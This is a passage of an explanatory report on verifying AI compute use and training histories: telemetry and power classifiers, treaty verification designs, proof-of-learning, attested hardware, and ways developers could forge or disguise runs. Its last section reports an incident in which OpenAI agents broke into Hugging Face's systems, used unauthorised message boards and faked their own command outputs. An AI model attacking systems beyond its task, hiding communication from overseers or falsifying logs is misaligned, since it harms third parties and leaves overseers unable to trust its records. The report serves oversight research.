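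That accuracy would still leave an auditor with many false alarms. The program wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the runs that were not training. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 ordinary jobs and ten hidden training runs. The program would probably flag all ten, along with about 306 ordinary jobs. An auditor could require stronger evidence before flagging a job, or watch each job for longer, since a frontier run lasts for months. Watching for longer helps less if the program makes the same mistake about a job every time.

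The researchers also disguised training as other work, and the program's accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguises that were new to it. The program detected at least 99.6 per cent of the training runs that used several chips at once, which is encouraging, but the largest machines in the tests had eight chips, and a frontier run uses thousands of times as many.

A more basic weakness of the counters is that software on the machine reads them, so whoever controls that software could invent readings or replay old ones. An auditor can avoid this by using a separate sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program distinguished training, inference and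 other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the update phase, when the chip waits for memory and draws less power.

The probe took 10 million readings a second, but the results barely changed when the researchers kept only one reading in 256, so a much cheaper sensor might be enough. The researchers also tried four ways to disguise training from the probe. These slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent on the models tested. A hidden run would therefore need roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours, and the developer would have to invent enough other work to explain all those hours.

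These results come from a single chip and models of 4 to 21 billion parameters. Every recording of training also contained at least one complete update, but a five-second recording of a much larger run might not. One disguise often succeeded until the researchers added a rule aimed at it, so their final detection rate of at least 98 per cent for that disguise is weak evidence that the method would catch a new one. The probe is also a security risk, because other researchers have recovered details of a model's design from similar signals. A developer would want to inspect the probe and control what data leaves the building.

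Network traffic can also help auditors distinguish training from serving customers. A group of a few hundred chips can usually serve customers on its own, with little more than text going in and out. A training run spread over a whole cluster has to share updates between all its chips, which produces very heavy traffic. An auditor could copy some of this traffic with a network tap, a device that duplicates what passes along a cable. Telecoms companies and stock exchanges already use taps, but engineers are still finding out whether they can tap the fastest links inside an AI data centre at a reasonable cost. No one has published accuracy figures for taps to compare with those for telemetry and power.

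The precision of a chip's calculations is a poor guide to whether it is doing training or inference, although many people assume that training needs more precise numbers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers. It suggests watching for changes to the weights in memory instead, and estimates that this method could be ready in under three years.

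All of these classifiers need examples from large clusters, and such examples are hard to get. Frontier developers have little reason to publish records of what they run, and the academic researchers who could publish everything have few chips. A 2026 proposal for open telemetry would have publicly funded computing centres publish chip readings from their own AI projects, labelled with the work that produced them. Switzerland's Alps system, which has more than 10,000 AI chips and trained the open model Apertus, could go first. The readings would help researchers build better classifiers and agree on common measurements. They would not show whether the classifiers can detect cheating, because the volunteers would have nothing to hide. A company might also present its participation as a substitute for an audit.

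### Cloud providers as record keepers

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company keeps a second set of records. It bills by the chip-hour, so it knows who rented how many chips and for how long. It also controls the machines, so a customer can't easily falsify the telemetry. Heim and colleagues (2024), whom Rahman and Tajdari quote, see cloud companies as "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers" of AI rules.

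The provider could also make an audit less intrusive. Baker and colleagues note that if a rule covers only model development, the provider could separate development from other uses, so the auditor would not need to examine customers' conversations.

To catch a training run that a developer has split among several providers, each provider would have to recognise training on its own machines, and somebody would have to combine the providers' records. False alarms would be a commercial problem as well as a technical one, because a provider that accuses innocent customers will lose them.

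A larger difficulty is that the provider keeping the records may not be independent of the company being audited. Google both rents out chips and develops Gemini, so in its own data centres it is both the record keeper and the audited company. Even a separate provider may depend on one AI developer for much of its income. As a partial answer, Baker and colleagues suggest giving providers a duty to report violations. A provider would then also come under suspicion if a violation came to light that it should have noticed but did not report.

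### Designs for checks between rival states

An ordinary audit can usually rely on invoices, electricity bills and the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips, because forging all of them consistently would take many people. But a government that controls its companies could organise such a forgery, so several groups have designed checks that would work even if these records were forged.

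Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND, divide the task into four parts. The verifier has to establish that:

- the declared work really took place as described;
- that work complied with the rules;
- the known clusters did no other large-scale work;
- there are no secret clusters.

A cheater needs to defeat only one of these checks, so the whole system is about as reliable as its weakest part. Even if the first two work perfectly, they don't solve the completeness problem. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of evidence, each of which should be able to cover all four parts on its own.

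| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | Attackers have often broken such features, and many flaws can't be repaired after manufacture |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Physical sensors | Meters compare power use and similar signals with the declared work | The link between power and computation is complicated |
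| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations to the verifier in private | The people involved may all be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff about the declared work | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | States use their own spies and surveillance | Other countries find the evidence hard to check |

The first layer shows most directly what a chip has done, but it could be the most expensive to repair. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each because of a security flaw would cost $120 billion. The last three layers need no new technology and could start soonest. They also suit AI well because a large project involves hundreds of people who might reveal it. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers have made much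 more progress.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reached a similar conclusion in 2025 from harsher assumptions. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assumed that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They also assumed rapid progress in algorithms, secret military uses of AI, and treaties that cover even those uses. Under these conditions, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. That effort would include installing simple verification devices in data centres and building a shared data centre that both sides have checked. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify.

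The first of those assumptions is a particular problem for compute accounting. Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of chips for months, which keeps the number of sites manageable. If a state can train a large model on many scattered clusters, the verifier has to count small sites too, and there are far more of them. The five-year figure is an untested expert judgement. The two reports aren't fully independent, since Brundage contributed to both.

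A working draft from 2026 describes one such system in more detail. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, sets out the design for the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It would work as follows:

1. Taps on the cables leaving each group of servers compute hashes of everything that passes. The verifier receives only the hashes.
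2. The developer keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and a list of what each part contained.
3. The verifier later chooses some hashes at random. The developer must feed the matching data into an isolated set of computers in its own data centre.
4. At least three separate machines repeat the work. The developer's side trusts one, the verifier's side another and a third party the third.
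5. If the machines agree, a short verdict leaves the room and everything else stays inside.

Instead of trusting each other's chips, both sides need to trust only very simple parts, such as the fused glass fibres that split a beam of light so that each side receives the same signal. The design also takes advantage of a cheating state's need for secrecy, because the state has to escape every random check to avoid being caught.

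Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than a tenth of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than a hundredth. Whether that is possible depends partly on how much traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre, which outsiders don't know. The servers must also have no way to communicate except through the taps. Cankaya considers it realistic to reduce hidden communication to a very low level, but not to eliminate it. Innocent faults are also a problem, because a mismatch between hashes doesn't show whether somebody cheated or a component failed. The agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, but excusing every fault would let a cheat pass off violations as component failures.

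Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the isolated computers. In one test that Cankaya cites, a single graphics chip took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that speed, 3,000 random checks would take about 28 days on one chip, or less than a day on 30 chips. Because only a random sample needs to be proved, proofs are more practical here than in a long evaluation where every answer must be proved, at least for models of that size.

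Two firms are building or testing parts of these designs. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with *DiFR* on a rack of H200s. It is also working on memory wipes, in which the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for parts of it back. If the data fills the memory, there is no room for a hidden model. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks such mechanisms. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Both firms would benefit from a market for verification equipment, so the team's published results will be better evidence than either firm's description of its own work.

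### What carries over from nuclear inspection

Much of this thinking comes from arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency asks separately whether a country's declarations are correct and whether they are complete, and Baker and colleagues built their four-part division on that distinction. The agency's inspectors read measuring devices on site under the owner's supervision, and Baker and colleagues would have inspectors read power meters the same way. When the agency can't resolve a discrepancy, it may have a facility's whole inventory measured again, even though that is slow and expensive.

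Nuclear inspectors have also had to examine objects whose design is secret. They developed information barriers, sealed instruments that measure the radiation from a warhead and show only whether it passes. The isolated computers in Cankaya's design do the same job for AI workloads. But arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. That is why Cankaya's design relies on separate machines and glass fibre.

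The analogy with nuclear material is weakest in that computing time can't be measured after it has been used. An inspector who doubts a figure for uranium can often weigh the uranium again, but if nobody measured what a cluster did in March, an inspector who arrives in June has to rely on records and people. Meters and taps therefore have to be in place before an agreement begins. The weights of a large model are also much easier to hide than a warhead, since they fit on a few disks.

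### Whether totals are enough

The designs differ in how much a verifier needs to know. Cankaya expects that knowing a model's total training compute, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to stop a state from developing or using AI in secret. In Cankaya's view, the most important rules concern which models a country runs and what it uses them for. A meter can't show whether a cluster is running an approved model or helping someone design a weapon. The system would therefore collect enough evidence to identify every forward pass, although a verifier would examine only a small sample.

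Baker and colleagues show that some rules require much less verification. If an agreement limits how much computing power each side may own, the verifier can count chips and ignore what they do. If it restricts only development, the verifier has to separate development from other work, but can then concentrate on development. These rules are blunt, but they intrude less on companies and their customers. Identifying every workload means keeping records of people's conversations with AI systems. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing these records would add only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of running the model, but some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no data. Cankaya asks readers whether the design tries to do too much.

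Changes in how developers improve their models strengthen the case for identifying workloads. A training threshold makes sense if training compute is a reasonable guide to what a model can do, but it is becoming a less reliable one. A developer can get better answers from the same model by letting it reason for longer, which uses inference compute and adds nothing to the training total. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts its weights according to the results. The model produces those attempts through inference, so much of this training may look on a power meter like ordinary service to customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a dependable basis for rules.

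In the example of 100,000 chips, suppose the developer attributes 60 per cent of its capacity to serving customers, but a tenth of that is really reinforcement learning for an undeclared model. The hidden work comes to about 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, more than the 5 per cent remainder, yet the accounts would still balance. An auditor would discover it only by checking what some of the supposed customer work was.

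Totals are still useful because, without them, an auditor could identify every workload in the sample and never learn that a third of the chips were missing from the records. They also help auditors decide which parts of a company to examine more closely, and auditors can start compiling them now from purchase records, cloud bills and meter readings. To check a developer's claim that it has trained no other large model, the most sensible approach is to reconcile the totals first and then identify the workloads in a random sample of the declared work, including work labelled as inference. Recording every forward pass seems excessive for a company's routine audit, but it is easier to justify under a treaty that restricts how states use their models, because no total could show whether they were complying.

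Any fixed threshold will become less useful as algorithms improve and developers need less compute to reach the same capability. A remainder too small for a dangerous model today may be large enough in a few years. Baker and colleagues accept that verification can't hold back a given capability for ever, and would use it to watch the most advanced systems while others prepare defences. Auditors would then have to reduce the permitted remainder regularly, even as growing chip fleets make the same number of FLOP a smaller share of the total.

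## Verifying how a model was trained

An auditor who has matched a developer's chips to its declared work must still check whether the declarations are true. Suppose a developer states that a training run used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, began from random weights and included no texts about making pathogens more dangerous. The auditor can't verify any of these claims from the finished model alone, because its weights are numbers with no record of how they were produced. The auditor also needs a history of the run and a way to detect a false one.

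### Rerunning part of a training run

Training changes a model's weights in a long series of small steps. In its simplest form, each step follows this rule:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η × g(Wₜ, Dₜ)

Wₜ is the model's weights after t steps, and Dₜ is the next batch of data. The gradient g gives the direction in which the model's error on that batch rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets how far the weights move in the opposite direction. Anyone who has the weights before a step, the batch and the code can calculate the weights after that step.

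A training transcript is the record an auditor needs to repeat any of these steps. It contains:

- the training data, in the order in which the model processed them;
- the code and settings, including the learning rate, the random seeds and details of the hardware and software;
- checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developer saved at intervals.

Developers routinely save checkpoints anyway. A check could go as follows:

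1. Before the run, the developer publishes fingerprints of the data, code and settings. During the run, it adds a fingerprint of each checkpoint.
2. After the run, the auditor picks some segments at random, a segment being the stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints. The developer can no longer tidy up its records, because any change would alter a fingerprint.
3. The developer supplies the checkpoints at either end of each chosen segment, along with the data and settings, and the auditor confirms that they match the fingerprints.
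4. The auditor trains the model through the segment and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint.
5. The auditor also checks that the run's first weights were really random. Otherwise the developer could start from a model it had already trained and leave the earlier training out of the account.

The two results in the fourth step will differ slightly even if the developer is honest, because of the same rounding differences that affect a model's answers. The auditor therefore measures the difference relative to how far the weights moved:

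error = ‖W′ − W‖ ÷ ½(‖W′ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W is the developer's checkpoint at the end, W′ is the end checkpoint from the auditor's rerun, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. If both runs moved the weights 10 units and ended up 0.3 apart, the error is 3 per cent. The auditor would accept that error if honest reruns often differ by as much.

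Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the auditor reruns 30 of them at random. The auditor has about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one false segment if 100 of the 1,000 are false, but only a 3 per cent chance if one is. Random reruns will therefore usually catch a developer who misdescribed much of the run, but will probably miss one who secretly added a small dataset to a single segment.

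Checks that rerun part of the training also require a lot of compute and storage. Rerunning 3 per cent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take nearly three months on 1,000 H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation. A checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes, and the developer has to keep every one until the auditor has chosen which parts of the run to repeat.

### From proving ownership to checking rules

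*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method to let owners prove that a stolen model was theirs. A thief has the final weights but not the checkpoints that led to them, so the owner can produce a training history that the thief would have to forge. The same record would let someone who outsources training to other people's computers check that the training was done.

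Jia and colleagues measured how closely rerunning training reproduces a model's weights, using two image classifiers, each trained on 50,000 small images. When they retrained the smaller one in full, with the same starting weights and the same order of data, the final weights were about 96 per cent as far from the original as those of an independently trained model. After a single step, the gap was about 0.1 per cent. Rounding differences build up over thousands of steps, so an auditor has to compare short segments. Software that removes some of the randomness reduced the gap for the whole run only to 57 per cent, slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. Rerunning training from checkpoints saved about once per pass through the data kept the gap well below the distance between independently trained models.

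To save effort, the auditor in this scheme reran only the largest changes in each pass, on the reasoning that a forged training history would contain sudden jumps. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a history would take at least as much work as training the model honestly.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) soon refuted that argument in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, producing forgeries that passed the check with a fraction of the computation earlier attempts needed. Several of these researchers had worked on the original method, which makes the result more convincing. They found that any tolerance for rounding leaves room for forgery, and that a predictable rule for choosing segments lets the forger influence which ones the auditor examines. They concluded that nobody could prove such a check secure without a better theory of how deep learning works. For example,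 it is unknown whether having a model's final weights makes it easier to invent a plausible training path to them.

Choosing what to check at random, after the developer has committed to its records, prevents the developer from predicting the checks. The auditor can also limit the tolerance by setting how closely spaced the checkpoints must be. Neither measure proves that the method is secure.

### Connecting transcripts to chips

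A government checking a developer faces a more capable opponent than a model's owner checking a thief. The developer carried out the training, so it knows the true history, and it may be willing to spend more on hiding that history than the original run cost. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) redesigned the scheme for this case and tied it to the chips used for training.

In Shavit's design, each AI chip briefly pauses at random moments while its built-in software copies the model weights in its memory and records a fingerprint of the copy. Inspectors later visit a random sample of chips, using a register that tracks each chip from factory to owner. For every fingerprint they find, the developer has to produce the transcript of a training run that would have led to exactly those weights. Both sides then rerun parts of that transcript on an isolated cluster they trust,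 and the verifier sees only the fingerprints and the verdict.

Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to sample each year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run within 30 days of its end. The calculation assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average and covers runs that reach at least twice the limit.

| Limit on training compute | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
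|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (about GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Large runs are easier to catch because they leave snapshots on more chips. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could enforce a limit near 10²⁵ FLOP across 10 million future chips three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

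These calculations are for a system that nobody had built. It would need new built-in software on the chips, and many chips already sold lacked the security features to support it. Shavit also had no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, so some chips would have to be exempt. The classifiers that Rahman and Tajdari and others have since developed could reduce the number of exempt chips. The design also depends on a transcript check that a determined developer can't fool, and Shavit left finding one as an open problem.

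### Making a false history harder to write

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets two conditions for soundly verifying what data a model was trained on. The declared checkpoints must come from real training on the declared data, and the developer must be unable to find a different dataset that would produce the same weights through honest training.

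To meet the condition about different datasets, they take two choices away from the developer. A seed calculated from the data determines both the random starting weights and the order in which the model sees the data:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

H is a fingerprint function, d₁ to dₙ are the items in the dataset, and r is a short random number that lets the developer run more than one experiment. If the developer later changes one character in one document, the seed changes, and the starting weights and data order no longer match the checkpoints. The developer also can't easily design false data to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when each item is used. This check is much stricter than the statistical test that Jia and colleagues used on the starting weights, which left a forger some freedom to choose them.

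To test whether the training was real, Choi and colleagues used a side effect of training. Just after a language model has trained on a passage, it predicts that passage unusually well, and the advantage then fades. They measured this as follows:

memorisation = (average error on text kept out of training) − (error on the passage)

If the developer trained on the declared data, memorisation of each segment's data should peak at the checkpoint that follows that segment. The auditor only has to run the model on a sample of the data, which takes little enough compute to test every segment. With 1 per cent of the data, the new tests use about 1.3 per cent of the original training compute. The auditor can then rerun training only for segments that look suspicious.

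The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens, with 18 checkpoints saved after the start of training. The researchers simulated four kinds of false training history.

| What is false | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| The developer joined parts of two runs | A jump in the weights; no lasting memory of earlier data |
| The developer made up some checkpoints | No peak in memorisation where there should be one |
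| The developer left out some data it claims to have used | Weaker memorisation than the declared data should produce |
| The model also trained on undeclared data | A larger change in weights than usual, and a mismatch when the auditor reruns the segment |

Undeclared data are the most worrying of these for a safety audit and the hardest to find. The memorisation test doesn't help, because auditors can't test passages they don't know about. Reruns did expose a segment to which the researchers had added 5 per cent of computer code or 50 per cent more text of the same kind. But Choi and colleagues say that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments and can't detect backdoors or copyright violations. A developer might also combine several kinds of forgery so that each hides the signs of another.

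The tests are also far from frontier scale. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, the GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a fifteen-millionth of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law. Choi and colleagues also examined public checkpoints of three Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. The memorisation effect became clearer as models grew, which is encouraging, but it seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

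A frontier developer may also use hardware that the auditor can't obtain. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could rerun a segment chosen by the auditor on its own machines, saving checkpoints at shorter intervals. The auditor would then choose one of the resulting shorter segments, and the process would repeat until the segment was small enough for the auditor to rerun independently. Splitting a 10²³ FLOP segment into 100 parts would reduce each part to about 42 minutes' work on 1,000 H100s. But if only one part were false, an auditor who checked one at random would have a 1 per cent chance of finding it, so the tests that need little compute would have to guide the choice.

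### Training on attested hardware

An auditor could rely on hardware that signs a statement about the training as it happens, rather than rerun the training. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built such a system for language models in *PAL\*M*, using an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, both running in a protected mode. The protected software takes fingerprints of the starting model, the data and the code, trains the model, and takes a fingerprint of the result. The processor then signs a statement that links these fingerprints and includes evidence that the H100 was genuine and correctly set up.

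The size of the datasets made checking the training data difficult. One common collection of training text takes up more than 800 gigabytes, which is too much to keep in protected memory. The software instead reads items in random order from a disk that the developer controls and could alter. It fingerprints each item it reads and combines the fingerprints in a way that doesn't depend on order, much as numbers add up to the same total in any order. The combined fingerprint matches that of the declared dataset only if the model trained on the same items.

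An auditor could check a claim about training data without seeing the data. A trusted body could examine a dataset, confirm that it contains no pathogen research and publish its fingerprint. The auditor would then only have to compare that fingerprint with the one recorded for the model's training data. Statements about each step could also link, in sequence, the filtered data, the trained model, the fine-tuned version and the compressed copy that customers use.

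Because the statement covers every item the software reads, it should reveal even a single extra document, which a random rerun would almost certainly miss. Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11 per cent for common operations. They say they aimed for low overhead compared with other protected computing on the same equipment, so the overhead compared with ordinary training may be higher. Developers also can't use the figure to predict the overhead of a run on thousands of chips, where protecting the traffic between chips could add more.

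The researchers checked their protocol with a program that searches for logical flaws and found that the protocol's guarantees held. But they assumed that the hardware works as intended and excluded physical attacks and leaks through signals such as timing. A developer that owns the machines has the most opportunity to try both. Occasional inspections might be enough to deter the developer in an ordinary audit, but Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to keep out foreign governments, or even the vendors' own governments.

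### Proving training mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof of training would let an auditor verify a training run without trusting the hardware or relying on a rerun. The developer would publish commitments to the data, the starting weights and the final weights, then prove that the final weights result from applying the training rule to those data at every step. The auditor would not see the data or the weights. The proof could also cover facts about the run, such as how much compute it used or whether every document passed a filter.

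The obstacle is again the amount of computation. The proof that Cankaya cites covered only a forward pass, and it took one chip 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens on a model with 13 billion parameters. If proving time rises in proportion to the computation when the backward pass is included, proving one training step on 4 million tokens would take one chip about 54 days. A run of 260 billion tokens has 65,000 such steps, which would take about 9,700 years.

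Sampling makes the idea less far-fetched, because 1,000 chips could prove 30 randomly chosen steps in less than two days. But the auditor would have the same sampling problem as with reruns, or a worse one, because 30 of 65,000 steps is less than 0.05 per cent of the run, compared with 3 per cent for 30 of 1,000 segments.

Researchers have been pessimistic about cryptographic proofs of training for years. Fang and colleagues attributed the slow progress to the difficulty of expressing training in a form that suits such proofs, and Choi and colleagues called the available methods impractically slow. In 2026, Chantasantitam and colleagues still judged attested hardware to be more efficient and scalable, although it was the approach they were proposing.

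| | Rerunning samples | Attested hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor has to trust | The tolerance, and the machines used for reruns | Chip makers, and the physical security of the developer's site | The cryptography and its programming |
| Does the auditor see the data? | Yes, unless the rerun takes place on a sealed cluster | No | No |
| Can it catch a small undeclared dataset? | Rarely | Yes, if the hardware is sound | Yes, if the proof covers every step |
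| Main obstacle | Cost of reruns, and forged histories | Attacks by the machines' owner | Far too slow for a large run |

Attested hardware looks like the best choice for routine audits because it covers the whole run at a cost a company might accept. Reruns would be a useful second check, particularly if the auditor suspects that someone has tampered with the hardware.

### When the model produces its own training data

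All these methods are easiest to use when the developer has the data before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of the data during training. For example, it might try to fix a bug in a program, run the program, search the web for the error message and try again. A grader scores each attempt. The attempts in each round depend on the weights from the previous round, so nobody can list them in advance.

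Reinforcement learning generates data during training, so the seed that Choi and colleagues calculate from the dataset can't be calculated beforehand, and they say that their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. Shavit had run into the same difficulty and found no obvious way for a developer to commit in advance to data that don't yet exist.

The developer could instead commit to each batch of attempts after the model has produced them and before they change the weights. The batch is then fixed, so the auditor can rerun the update like any other training step. But the auditor must also confirm that the model wrote the attempts. Otherwise the developer could write lessons in a forbidden skill and record them as the model's work.

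Producing an attempt is inference, so methods for checking a live service could help here. *INTELLECT-2* used *TOPLOC* in this way so that the project's organisers could check work from other people's computers, but an auditor would be checking the organisers themselves. Amodo is building its pilot around *DiFR*, so it could provide some of the equipment for checking attempts, but the updates would still need a separate check.

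Training that uses tools or live environments is harder to verify. A web search gives different results a month later, and a program may behave differently once its other components have changed. The auditor can feed the recorded replies back to the model and check whether it continues the same way, but this can't establish that the replies were genuine. If the environment is self-contained, such as a set of programming exercises, the developer can commit to a complete copy that the auditor restarts later. That won't work for live websites or conversations with real people, so the auditor would need signed records from the other side or have to accept the developer's log.

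The transcript should also include the grader. If the grader is another model, the auditor needs its weights and instructions. If people gave the scores, the auditor can't rerun their judgements but could ask some of them to confirm what they wrote. Large training systems may generate attempts with a slightly older copy of the weights while updating a newer one, so the transcript has to identify which copy produced each attempt.

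Attested hardware could let auditors check a training run without repeating it, by signing a record of the model's attempts, scores and updates as they happened. The record would not show whether a reply from outside the protected machines was genuine.

### Data and weights from other models

Developers also train models on text generated by other models. The transcript can prove which text the developer used without proving where that text came from. A small model might get much of its capability from a large, undeclared one, and the small model's transcript would omit the compute used to train the large model.

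Jia and colleagues dealt with a similar problem for models that start from another model's weights. They required a separate proof for the earlier model, and for any model before that, back to one trained from random weights. An auditor could extend this chain to models that supplied training data. Each link adds another chance of wrongly rejecting an honest developer. If each check accepts an honest history 99 per cent of the time, a chain of five does so about 95 per cent of the time, because the probabilities multiply. The auditor also can't extend the chain past a model from a company that won't cooperate, or past web text whose author is unknown.

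### What a verified transcript leaves open

A verified transcript lets an auditor calculate how much compute a declared run used and check whether the run included a given dataset. It can also improve tests of the finished model. Choi and colleagues point out that an auditor who knows a model was trained on code for exploiting software flaws can focus on testing its hacking abilities.

A verified training transcript does not show that the model is safe. Training on acceptable data can still produce a model that deceives its users or helps with an attack, and the auditor can find that out only by testing the model. A model may also become more capable after the transcript ends, through longer reasoning or new tools. Ansari estimates that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute when it runs.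 A developer could then stay well below a training limit, with an accurate transcript, and still offer the capability that the limit was meant to cover.

A verified transcript also doesn't show that the developer trained no other model. Shavit suggested that companies start publishing fingerprints of their transcripts voluntarily, to show that the method works and establish a common standard, but acknowledged that this would not rule out undisclosed runs. In Shavit's full design, the snapshots help inspectors detect such runs, because the developer has to explain the weights found on any chip they choose. Without snapshots, the auditor has to compare the total compute in the verified transcripts with the amount the developer's chips could have performed.

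## Auditors inside the company

If the declared work doesn't match what the chips could have done, someone has to ask the developer's staff why. Auditors on the premises can do that, and may also find records and habits that nobody thought to declare. In 2026, outsiders gained this kind of access to leading AI companies through short investigations after incidents and as embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

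### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) confirm all these terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

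Wijk and Cotra worked for METR, and Greenblatt, from the non-profit Redwood Research, was a METR contractor. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the evidence.

The day before METR reached an agreement with OpenAI, it published a list of what a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should be able to run every model involved, reproduce its behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. At OpenAI, the investigators got transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution because the model had just attacked another company, but it meant that the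 investigators could not test how the model would have behaved in slightly different circumstances.

Six of the seven questions resembled ones that METR had proposed. They covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a pattern, how well the safeguards worked and how well OpenAI was handling its own investigation.

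OpenAI also chose the period the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July. It has said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. The inquiry could therefore establish a good deal about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have foreseen it.

The investigators planned to stay two days. They had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out gaps in the evidence, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI found these with a simpler search for the message board the agents had used to communicate. The investigators also had a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files.

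They checked the transcripts against this copy by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that they had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. This was a good way to look for omissions, but OpenAI supplied both sets of records, so it would catch an accidental gap more reliably than a deliberate one.

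The agents had also tampered with the evidence, faking the output of some of their own commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The fakes that the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Auditors usually worry that a company will falsify its logs, but here they also had to consider that the model might have done so.

Most transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators handed much of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had also produced 122 of the newly supplied transcripts, so a model involved in the incident helped investigate it. Nothing suggests that Sol protected itself, but its work was unreliable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt describing the agents' output as "often missing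 key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The investigators checked samples by hand, but both the transcripts and the agents' analyses were hard to follow.

OpenAI limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to their conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again affected their decisions while drafting the report and negotiating redactions. A better redaction clause would not remove that pressure, because outside auditors would still need companies to invite them.

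The inquiry doesn't match any single AI Assurance Level. Its interviews and unredacted transcripts were closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, but it fell short of even AAL-1 in length and in access to the main model. It also did not cover the compute records or training logs that AAL-2 requires. The inquiry provides fairly strong evidence about one week in July but very little assurance about OpenAI as a company.

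### Why OpenAI did not have to report the break-in

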